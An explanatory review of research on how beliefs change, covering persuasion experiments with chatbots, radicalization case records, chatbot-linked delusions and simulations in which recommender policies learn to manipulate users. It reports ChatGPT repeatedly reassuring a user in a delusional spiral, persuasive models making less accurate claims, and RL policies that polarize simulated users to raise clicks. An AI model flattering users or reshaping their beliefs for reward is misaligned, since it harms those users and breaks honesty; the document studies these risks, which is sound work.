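Political opinions seem harder to change when people know the subject well. In a December 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters around 10 points.

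The largest experiments, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in Science the same month, involved almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the original effect remained among those the researchers contacted again.

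The gap between the feed and conversation results comes partly from how the experiments are designed. In the chatbot studies, participants discuss one belief for several minutes, and researchers ask about that belief right afterward. In a feed experiment, researchers change a mixture of posts on every subject and then ask about politics in general. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, and part of the immediate effect fades. Still, the conspiracy result lasted two months, so these explanations can't account for all of it.

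In all of these studies, researchers paid people to have a short conversation. In the reported cases where someone's beliefs spiraled during heavy chatbot use, the person sought out the chatbot and talked to it for much longer.

### What an average hides

An average effect of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that 4% of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. In general, if a share *p* of people move by Δ points and the others don't move, the mean moves by *p*Δ.

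How small a change in the mean an experiment can detect depends on the number of people and the spread of their answers. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the smallest effect that a standard test will detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/*n*).

This comes to 2.2 points for 2,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows how often such an experiment would detect an effect if a small share of the treated group moved by 50 points in the same direction.

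| Share who move 50 points | Change in the mean | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 10% |
| 2% | 1 point | 24% |
| 4% | 2 points | 68% |
| 8% | 4 points | Over 99% |

If 4% of people changed their minds completely, an experiment with 4,000 participants would fail to detect the effect about one time in three. If 1% did, it would fail nine times out of ten, even though 20 people in the treated group would have moved halfway across the scale. Surveying people before the experiment helps, because their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later answers. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 15 points and the smallest detectable effect drops to 1.3 points, which is still more than twice the effect in the first row.

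Movements in opposite directions are even easier to miss. If 2% of people move 50 points to the left and another 2% move 50 points to the right, the mean doesn't change, however large the experiment.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the first experiment on the copy of YouTube, the 95% interval for conservatives extended to 4 points. The researchers describe this as 16% of people moving up one step on every question, since each step on a five-point question is worth 25 points and 0.16 × 25 = 4. An average of 4 could also come from 8% of people moving 50 points, although most conservatives started too close to the end of the scale to move that far. For the Facebook experiment, if the standard deviation were 25 points, the limit of 0.12 standard deviations would be 3 points, or 6% of people moving 50 points. These are the largest shares consistent with the averages, and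 nothing in either study suggests that the true shares are that large.

Experimenters could learn more from data they already have by counting the people in each group who moved a long way. Suppose 10 of 2,000 people in the control group appear to move 50 points because they misread a question or answered carelessly. If 30 of 2,000 people in the treated group appear to move that far, the difference would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. The mean would differ by only half a point, so the usual test of means would probably not detect an effect. Chandio and Nithyanand had no randomly assigned control group, so they couldn't make this comparison.

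Percentages like those in the X experiment set a minimum for how many people moved, but they don't measure how far. If the share of people who hold an opinion is 5.5 percentage points higher in one group, then by that estimate at least 5.5% of people would answer differently depending on their feed, though they may have been close to switching already.

### When nobody in the sample radicalizes

If researchers look for individual cases and find none, the rate of radicalization could still be above zero. A shortcut called the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound. If a share *p* of the population would radicalize, the chance of finding no cases among *n* randomly chosen people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

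Chen and colleagues' panel had 1,181 people. If none of them had radicalized, the rate could still be as high as 3/1,181, or about one in 400. On a platform with 1.5 billion users, that would be almost 4 million people. Ruling out the rate of one in 100,000 from the beginning of this discussion would take 300,000 participants without a single case.

Even these limits apply only if the researchers would have detected a case of radicalization. Chen and colleagues recorded what people watched but did not measure whether their beliefs changed during the study, so a participant could have radicalized without appearing in the results. If a survey catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to about 0.5%. Averages from the feed experiments don't solve this problem, because most of those studies don't report whether any individual moved to an extreme position.

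The sample also has to include the people at risk. Stray and colleagues analyzed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, because the others removed it within a week or completed no survey. They found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which supports the comparison between groups but doesn't make the participants typical of all users. Someone who has come to distrust universities and the media is probably less likely to install a university's tracking software, and recruiting more people in the same way would not fix that.

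It may not be possible to recruit many more people anyway. The team that built the copy of YouTube had trouble finding enough participants for sessions of that length, even through a large commercial survey company. It concluded that effects too small for it to detect may always be difficult to identify under controlled conditions.

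## Case records of fast and extreme belief change

Experiments can easily miss rare changes in belief, so researchers also use case records, which start with people who ended up with extreme or false beliefs and trace how they got there. These records provide most of the evidence that such changes are rare but real. They include newspaper profiles, a public inquiry, databases of offenders and, more recently, transcripts of conversations with chatbots.

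One well-documented case can prove that a change is possible but not how often it happens, because newspapers don't profile people who watched the same videos and kept the same opinions. It also rarely establishes the cause, since the people in these records were usually searching, talking to friends and dwelling on grievances at the same time.

### Caleb Cain

The best-known case is Caleb Cain, whom Kevin Roose profiled in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019). Cain gave Roose his YouTube history, which listed more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches going back to 2015. Few other accounts of this kind are supported by any record.

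Cain was a liberal who had dropped out of community college and was broke and depressed. In late 2014, he says, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host who also campaigned against feminism. Over the next two years, Cain followed his recommendations to many other right-wing creators. Roose considers the transformation complete by election night in November 2016. Cain then started watching openly white nationalist channels. In 2018, left-wing videos began to appear among his recommendations, and he gradually changed his mind again. He left the far right nearly five years after discovering it.

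The change took about two years, which is not fast. Cain watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as in 2015, so the total for the two years was below 6,000. Not all of them were political. The invented moderate who converts after three videos changes much faster than Cain did, and after watching far less.

How far he moved is less clear, because nobody measured his beliefs at the time and the only evidence is his later description. He came to believe that innate differences in IQ explained racial disparities and that Muslim immigrants threatened Western civilization. He says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the need for a white ethnostate, but PBS introduced him in a broadcast interview as someone who had "embraced white nationalism".

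YouTube's part in the change is even harder to determine. The log begins in 2015, so the account of the crucial first recommendation relies on Cain's memory. A list of videos and searches also can't show what he would have found without recommendations. He had browsed the message board 4chan as a teenager, so he was already familiar with rougher parts of the internet. Molyneux himself moved further to the right during these years, so a loyal viewer of his channel would have seen increasingly extreme videos without ever clicking on a recommendation.

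Recommendations also helped Cain leave the far right, so anyone who blames them for his radicalization should probably give them some credit for his reversal. Some left-wing creators deliberately covered the same subjects as the far right so that YouTube would recommend their videos to the same people. Cain watched one debate to cheer on Lauren Southern, a far-right activist he admired, and reluctantly decided that her opponent had won.

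Roose's article also says that Google's researchers added reinforcement learning to the recommender to broaden viewers' tastes and keep them watching longer. In a talk in February 2019, Minmin Chen, one of the researchers, called this YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used the technique but disputed that it was the most successful change. If Chen's dates are right, the launch came after early 2017, too late to explain how Cain first became radical.

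Roose says he has heard countless versions of Cain's story. He also cites an analysis by the investigative site Bellingcat, which found that members of far-right chat rooms named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. These are converts' own explanations, given afterward, and the chat rooms did not include people who saw the same videos and were not persuaded.

### The Christchurch attacker

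On March 15, 2019, an Australian white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020) presents the findings of the government's public inquiry into the attack. The inquiry's conclusion was much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that YouTube radicalized the attacker.

The attacker told the Royal Commission of Inquiry that he rarely commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration. In a passage that The Conversation quotes, the commissioners accepted that the evidence they had seen was consistent with his account. They concluded that the extremist material he had seen on YouTube and elsewhere online "may have contributed" to the attack, and that it was plausible to think it had. They gave more weight to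 his personality, his ethno-nationalist views, and the money from his father that let him live without a job or much contact with other people.

None of this is a finding about recommendations, and the government's terms of reference barred the Royal Commission of Inquiry from investigating media platforms.

Later research has undermined even the weaker conclusion. Chris Wilson and colleagues at the University of Auckland doubted the attacker's account and searched 4chan's anonymous politics board for his posts. They compared the time and country shown on each post with his travels, and looked for his habitual phrases and grammatical mistakes. They excluded posts that matched on only one or two of these points. According to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), Wilson and Michal Dziwulski found 400 posts from the five years before the attack. In 2015 he was already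 calling for the killing of people of color in places such as churches.

Identifying an anonymous writer by style is never certain, though the travel dates make a chance match much less likely. If the posts are his, he misled the inquiry on the point people now cite it for. The researchers say that 4chan was crucial to his radicalization, which may be true. The posts show a man who was already violent in 2015 and became more so but, like Cain's viewing log, they can't show what he would have become without the forum.

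The posts do help with the question of speed, mainly by showing how much the answer depends on the starting date. RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* (2020) summarizes the early part of the timeline.

| Starting point | Time until the attack |
|---|---|
| First political thoughts about immigration, at age 12 by his own account | About 16 years |
| First of the 4chan posts | About five years |
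| First known calls for mass killing | About four years |
| His mother notices that his racism is becoming more extreme | About two years |
| First known planning document | 13 months |

All five are defensible. A newspaper could truthfully report that he radicalized over 16 years, or that he committed mass murder two years after alarming his mother.

### How long radicalization takes in offender databases

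Researchers who collect many cases have to choose the same start and end points for everyone. *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Jayasumana and Klausen, 2021) covers 299 American and British jihadists who radicalized between 2001 and 2020. Research assistants searched news articles and court documents for dated signs of growing extremism, such as withdrawing from society or seeking a new religious authority, which took about ten hours per person. The study measures the time from the first sign anyone observed until the person acted, which can mean an attack, a trip to join a terrorist group or nonviolent support such as raising money.

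The researchers also timed 21 violent incels ("involuntary celibates"), men from an online movement known for its hatred of women.

The other main source is PIRUS, a database of extremists who radicalized in the United States. *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018), from START, a research consortium led by the University of Maryland, uses PIRUS to study Americans who tried to join foreign conflicts. It measures the time from each person's first exposure to extremist beliefs to their first attempt to travel.

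| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 299 jihadists | 24 months | 34 months |
| – only fought abroad | 15 months | Not given |
| – only violence at home | 18 months | Not given |
| – only nonviolent support | 34 months | Not given |
| – both fought abroad and violence at home | 40 months | Not given |
| 21 violent incels | 36 months | 51 months |
| US foreign fighters in PIRUS, 2005 | Not given | 18 months |
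| US foreign fighters in PIRUS, 2016 | Not given | 13 months |

The ranges are wide. Two of the incels took ten years, and the standard deviation for the jihadists is 31 months, nearly as large as the mean. Jayasumana and Klausen found no statistically significant difference between the jihadists and the incels, although their medians are a year apart.

They also write that most people radicalize to the point of action in less than a year. That can't be right if the median is 24 months, since half the group took at least that long. Perhaps they meant the most common duration, which is shorter than the median when a few people take very long.

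The fastest cases matter more than the median in deciding how fast a simulated user may change, but one can infer little about them from the published averages. Two standard curves fit the figures for the jihadists fairly well. Under an exponential curve, a person who hasn't yet acted is equally likely to do so in any month, so the share who act within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/33.7). Under a lognormal curve, the logarithms of the durations are normally distributed.

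| | Published | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.7 months | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Median | 24.0 months | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| Standard deviation | 30.8 months | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| Share who act within a year | Not given | 30% | 20% |
| Share who act within three months | Not given | 8.5% | 0.6% |

About 25 of the 299 would have acted within three months under the first curve, and about two under the second. Someone with the individual records could count them, but a developer who has only the mean and the median could be wrong by a factor of 14.

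Selection may distort the fast end of the range too. The researchers could include only people for whom they had detailed enough sources, which they acknowledge introduced bias. Someone who went from first interest to an airport in six weeks probably left fewer dated records than someone who spent four years arguing with relatives.

These durations also differ from what a simulation needs, which is the time a belief takes to change. Jayasumana and Klausen start timing at the first visible sign, which may come well after the person's private opinions began to change, and stop at a crime, which may come long after the person was fully convinced. A man who accepted jihadist ideas in a fortnight and then spent two years saving for a ticket would count as a two-year case. Most people with extreme beliefs never commit a crime, so they never enter these databases, and Cain would not have either.

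### Did social media speed it up?

START treats the fall from 18 to 13 months as preliminary evidence that social media accelerates radicalization, but the evidence isn't strong. The database has 116 people who only fought or tried to fight abroad between 2005 and 2016, about ten a year, and START notes that the average varied considerably from year to year. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. In 2016 a recruit could try to join the Islamic State, which had declared a caliphate two years earlier and was inviting foreigners to come.

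Policing may also have shortened the durations. Of the would-be fighters who used social media, 39% reached a conflict zone, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and START thinks open platforms made people easier to identify and stop. If the police catch someone sooner, the recorded case ends sooner, which would make online radicalization look faster even if people's beliefs changed at the same speed.

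The comparison of online and offline routes is more informative. START counts social media's role as primary if the person first encountered the ideology there and did at least half of their socializing within the movement there, and as secondary if it reinforced beliefs first picked up face to face. Among 295 extremists from 2011 to 2016, the role was primary for 17% and secondary for 56%, with no sign of any role for the remaining 27%. Among far-right extremists, over the longer period from 2005, it was primary for only 2%.

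That fits poorly with the popular story of a young man drifting to the far right alone in his bedroom. Only 81 of the 479 extremists are recorded as using YouTube in their radicalization or planning. In an undated summary of the same database, START adds that far-right extremists typically took longer to radicalize than Islamist or far-left ones. But the records mostly predate 2017, and START defines social media by communication between users, which fits forums better than watching recommended videos. Court files are also more likely to mention a co-conspirator than recommendations on a homepage.

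More recent figures are higher. *Thinking about Predictors of Radicalization to Violence*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, cites an analysis of PIRUS in which the internet played some role in over 90% of US cases in the last ten years. This figure alone is almost no evidence about risk, because there is no comparison group. The New York Times profile of Cain mentions that 94% of Americans aged 18 to 24 used YouTube in 2019, so nearly any group of young Americans would be mostly YouTube users.

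Suppose that 90% of extremists used a certain platform. Without knowing what share of otherwise similar people used it, we can't tell whether its users were more likely than non-users to become extremists. If 85% did, users were about 1.6 times as likely. If 95% did, they were only about half as likely.

### Teenagers

Security services have warned since 2024 that some minors radicalize within months or even weeks. When Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, Mike Burgess, the head of its domestic intelligence agency, said that more Australians were radicalizing, and faster. Two months later Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that 13% of the people it was investigating for involvement in terrorism in the UK were under 18, three times as many as three years before.

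These people have access to files that academics will never see, and their warnings deserve some weight. But the number of minors the agency investigates depends partly on where it looks. And a remark that someone radicalized "in weeks" can't be compared with the medians in the databases unless the speaker specifies when the process started and ended.

Age alone can make young people seem to radicalize quickly. Someone who first sees extremist material at 13 and is arrested at 15 can't have taken more than two years to radicalize, whereas a man of 40 can easily have taken ten. If the proportion of teenagers among suspects rises, the average time to radicalize will fall even if nobody at any given age radicalizes faster than before.

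The older databases contain too few minors to settle this. In Jayasumana and Klausen's larger collection of more than 1,200 jihadists, the median age at the first offense was 23. Based on their 299 timelines, they doubt the common assumption that young people are quick to act, although the younger incels often did act relatively soon after embracing the ideology. Australia's government has since commissioned *TRAP-18 and Young People* (Winter, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), a study of people aged 14 to 25, but its purpose is to find out how well an existing checklist for assessing terrorism risk works for this age group, not to measure how quickly their beliefs change.

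So the claim about weeks is plausible for some teenagers, and there is no published distribution that would say for how many.

### Delusions during conversations with chatbots

The fastest well-documented changes involve delusions that developed in conversations with chatbots, rather than political extremism. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed one case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet and make a force-field vest possible. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery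 after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real.

Brooks's case is better evidence than Cain's story in one important way, because the reporters had the transcript and could see what the chatbot told him and when, without relying on his memory. The transcript also makes the chatbot's contribution hard to deny, because the supposed discovery took shape in the conversation. It still can't show whether he would have had some other crisis that month without the chatbot.

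Brooks changed in 21 days, during which he talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, or 14 hours a day. This is extremely fast in days but slow in hours of contact, at least compared with the experiments in which a few minutes of conversation noticeably shifted people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The same is true of Cain, who could listen to his favorite creators all day while he packed boxes in a warehouse.

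By November 2025 the newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. As with other case collections, reporters found these people because something had gone badly wrong, so the count is a minimum for ChatGPT's users and can't be used to calculate a rate.

The companies can estimate rates because they have everyone's conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for several kinds of distress. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

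OpenAI counted possible signs of illness in what users wrote, whatever the cause, so the count doesn't show that ChatGPT made half a million people mentally ill in a week. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is a higher rate than OpenAI's 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Many of the people in OpenAI's count were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, and some may have been describing a relative or writing a novel.

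Detection errors matter a lot at such low rates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, these false alarms would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The estimate could also be too low, because someone with a delusion may write about it calmly, as a business plan or a physics question. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since the same people may show signs week after week.

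The same post reports that an update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what OpenAI wants. That figure measures the chatbot's replies, not whether users' delusions became less common.

For Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues used an AI model to rate about 1.5 million whole conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that someone was persecuting them. Milder cases were much more common.

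Anthropic's figure of one in 1,300, or 0.08%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but they measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of people who showed signs of illness in a week, while Anthropic's is the share of conversations that might mislead someone, regardless of whether the person was ill or believed what Claude told them. The two shares also change differently as use goes up. If risky conversations were scattered at random, a person who had 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one, but they are probably concentrated among fewer people, who have many.

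Neither company measured what users believed before and after their conversations. To find out how often a chatbot causes delusions, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all. So far, Brooks's case and the others documented show that a person can develop a delusion over weeks of intense conversation, and the companies' rates show what share of conversations might need closer review.

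Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or judgment. A developer who trained a chatbot to maximize such ratings would therefore reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people, and the chatbot might learn to behave this way.

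## Tests that train AI policies on simulated users

Several tests of whether an AI policy learns to manipulate simulated users start from an argument that Stuart Russell made in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that a system can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict than by showing them things they already like to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a system that learns from clicks would push users toward extremes without anyone planning it. He included the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

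By 2021, readers of the book were asking whether any evidence shows this happening. The argument could be right in principle but matter little in practice, because changing people is hard. The extra clicks from a slightly more predictable user might be too few to distinguish from random variation, or few compared with the clicks a system gets by matching existing tastes. A system can also make someone more predictable without changing what they want. If it introduces a viewer to a channel that suits them, it can expect clicks on the channel's next ten videos.

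Tests with simulated users can't show how real people react to recommendations, because someone has to decide how the simulated users react. The tests can show what a policy would learn if people did react that way. It therefore matters how far and how fast the simulated users in each test have to change their minds for its result to hold.

### Giving up clicks now to get more later

In reinforcement learning, designers set how much the future counts with a number called the discount factor, γ. The policy learns to maximize

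*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, *r*₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the current recommendation counts, and the policy is short-sighted. If γ is 0.999, a click 30 recommendations from now counts 97% as much as a click now. Such a policy gains by giving up a few clicks early on if that makes the user click more later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a policy with this second setting. To define "user tampering", they imagine a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. A policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what a policy trained the same way in that world would recommend.

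In their simulation, the policy recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, one of five simulated users, starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing articles, and right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles when they get a left-wing one. The researchers based this on a real experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they say their version is greatly simplified.

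The policy learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it first recommended left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the second half of the run, it recommended left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, since the simulation gives it no way to change a centrist.

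To use an invented figure, suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If the policy recommends seven right-wing articles first, it gets 0.7 clicks from them but raises the rate from 40% to 75%. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

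Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the rate at 75% because they thought a user who clicks on everything from one side would be unrealistic. Their test therefore already includes a simple plausibility filter. A stricter cap would reduce the gain but not remove it. With a cap of 50%, the best plan in the invented example still brings almost 14 clicks.

A limit on speed works differently because the incentive to manipulate also depends on the length of the run. If each right-wing article can raise the rate by only 2% of its value, no plan for 30 articles gets more than the 12 clicks available without manipulation. But in a run of 300 articles, the policy could get about 204 clicks instead of 120 by recommending 32 right-wing articles first. A speed limit in a short test can therefore hide an incentive that would appear in a longer one.

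A much simpler program earned about as much reward as the learned policy. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the run and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept leading to the manipulative strategy even though a safer one earned almost as much reward. About three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarize the user a little, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. But if manipulation has such a small advantage in a tidy simulation, the advantage might be too small for a policy to learn from on a real platform, as doubters of Russell's argument suspected.

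### Are extreme users worth more?

The strategy works only under the assumption that polarized users click more. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by Kasirzadeh and Evans, shows what can happen without that assumption.

Sparr's users have a political belief between −1 (left) and +1 (right). A user's belief moves toward content that is close to it and away from content that is far from it. Users are most likely to click on content that matches their belief, and this maximum chance is the same for moderates and extremists. Users may leave the platform if the recommendations bore them.

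When Sparr rewarded the policy for every click, it changed the simulated users' beliefs only a little on average. It gathered them around two fairly moderate positions and hardly ever recommended far-left or far-right content. When he rewarded it only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, it moved most users to one end of the scale or the other. With mildly partisan users, it first recommended mild content from their own side, then switched to extreme content once they trusted the platform.

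| Reward | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Every click | 60% | 15% |
| Only clicks on far-left or far-right content | 59% | 18% |
| Only clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

Sparr sees the lower figures for the manipulative policies as a strong argument against using them. But the polarizing policy does worse by only one percentage point on clicks and three on departures, which someone with a political aim might gladly accept.

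The contrast between the two simulations shows how much Russell's argument depends on the premise that extreme users are better customers. Whether real users fit that premise probably depends on what the platform rewards. On the news site that D'Ignazi and colleagues built, people with extreme views highlighted articles more often, so a policy rewarded for highlights could have earned more if more users held extreme views.

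A limit on belief shifts would make no difference to Sparr's result with the ordinary reward, because those users hardly moved. It also might not prevent the polarization, because the individual shifts are so small. A typical right-leaning user moves from +0.3 to around +0.8 over a run of up to 500 recommendations. That is an average shift of only 0.001 points per recommendation, which would not look implausible to a designer checking them one at a time.

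### Short-sighted policies can shift users too

If manipulation pays only in the long run, an obvious remedy is to set γ to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this is less reliable than it sounds. (Their title refers to an algorithm changing the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users.)

They use four terms to describe incentives. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the training method eventually leads the system to that behavior, and *hidden* if it doesn't, however long training lasts. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Setting γ to 0 leaves the incentive present and is meant to keep it hidden.

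To check whether it stays hidden, the researchers used a game in which a system plays against its own past. In each round it cooperates or defects, and the reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A short-sighted system should therefore always defect, even though this earns −½ per round and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation stands for giving up any immediate reward to gain more later, such as by changing a user now to get more clicks in the future, so a system that cooperates fails the test.

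Systems trained in the ordinary way nearly always passed. Many failed when the researchers used population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher, so they survived and spread, although each was still learning only from its immediate reward. A company that tests several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement may be selecting in a similar way.

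Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, a short-sighted system kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it rarely changed its behavior, most of its cooperative rounds came right after another, and it attributed the benefit of the previous choice to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Its users become more interested in the topic of whatever article is at the top, so their interests shift under any recommender. They also come back more often if they like that article. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers' remedy was to keep moving each system to a different copy of the environment so that it didn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the game but not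 on the news site.

The game has no users, so a limit on belief shifts is irrelevant to it. On the news site, a limit would reduce the change in users' interests, but the recommender also changed who used the site. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. A recommender can make its audience more predictable by driving away the people it predicts badly, and because this changes nobody's mind, it would not violate a rule about beliefs.

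### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted policy with a long-horizon one on the same simulated users. They also proposed a way to measure whether the resulting changes are a problem.

The simulation represents a user's preferences, *u*, and an item, *x*, as two-number vectors of length 1, so both are points on a circle. The item's value to the user, *uᵀx*, is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

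Users don't always pick the best item. The chance of picking *x* is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by *e* to the power of β*uᵀx*, so users with a higher β are more predictable. If a slate contains equal amounts of a perfect match and of an item at right angles to the user's preferences, a user with β = 1 picks the match 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

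The researchers made β depend on the user's position on the circle. It peaks at 80°, with a value of 1, and at 270°, with a value of 4, while most users start near 130°. A policy therefore gets more engagement from a user at 270° simply because that user is more predictable, which expresses Russell's argument mathematically.

The preference dynamics come from a theory in economics, by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. After each slate, the simulated user expects later slates to look like an exaggerated version of it. The user then compares possible new preferences, *u′*, by asking what they would pick from those slates if they had them. Each *u′* gets the score

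0.9 × (value of those picks under *u*) + 0.1 × (value of those picks under *u′*),

averaged over the slates the user expects. The higher the score, the more likely the user is to adopt *u′*. Users thus tend to drift toward liking what they expect to get, although their present tastes have nine times as much weight. Someone who expects nothing but cycling videos will find it convenient to like cycling.

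### Measuring a shift against a safe one

Some changes in taste are fine, so a test needs something to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues suggest two "safe shifts". The simplest is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is how the user would have changed if a recommender had picked items at random. They then take the items that the user really chose and add up the difference between their value under the user's actual preferences and their value under the safe ones:

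*D* = Σ (*xₜᵀuₜ* − *xₜᵀuₜ*ˢᵃᶠᵉ).

If chance affects the outcome, they use the average. In an invented example with two steps, the first number in each list is interest in sports and the second is interest in conspiracy theories. The user starts at (1, 0), which means all sports, and stays there under the safe shift.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User's preferences under the policy | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
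| Item chosen | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Value under these preferences | 0.96 | 1 |
| Value under the initial preferences | 0.6 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.36 | 1 |

Engagement is 1.96 out of a possible 2, but the same items would score only 0.6 under the user's original preferences, so the distance is 1.36. If the user's preferences would have drifted to (0.8, 0.6) by the second step even with random recommendations, the second item's safe value would be 0.6 instead of 0, and the distance from the natural shift would be 0.76.

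The measure can miss changes in preferences because it uses only the items the user chose. For example, a user's preferences could move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while they watch only videos that are half about sports and half about conspiracy theories. Those videos have the same value under both sets of preferences, so the distance is zero even though the user's tastes have changed completely.

Designers can also use these values in training by rewarding the policy for choices the user would have valued under their initial preferences and under the natural shift. The table gives the average total for each policy.

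| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with the safe-shift terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy drove users to one spot on the circle. The short-sighted policy pushed them the same way, but less strongly, while users given random recommendations drifted toward the other peak. The long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value under the users' original preferences. The safe-shift terms largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company might disagree.

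This setup is a sensible way to test a detector, but the results aren't evidence of how easily real people change. Nobody measured the preference dynamics in people, and the researchers placed the two peaks on the circle themselves so that a policy would have something to exploit. They state both points openly and don't claim that the results would carry over to real users.

The method might carry over to real platforms. The researchers trained a second model only on slates and choices, the kind of record that a real platform has. It predicted users' preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the preference dynamics, which the model did not have. It overrated the unpenalized long-horizon policy, giving it a combined score of 8.91 for the three columns when the true figure was 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalized one. On a real platform, nobody could find such an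 error by looking up users' true preferences.

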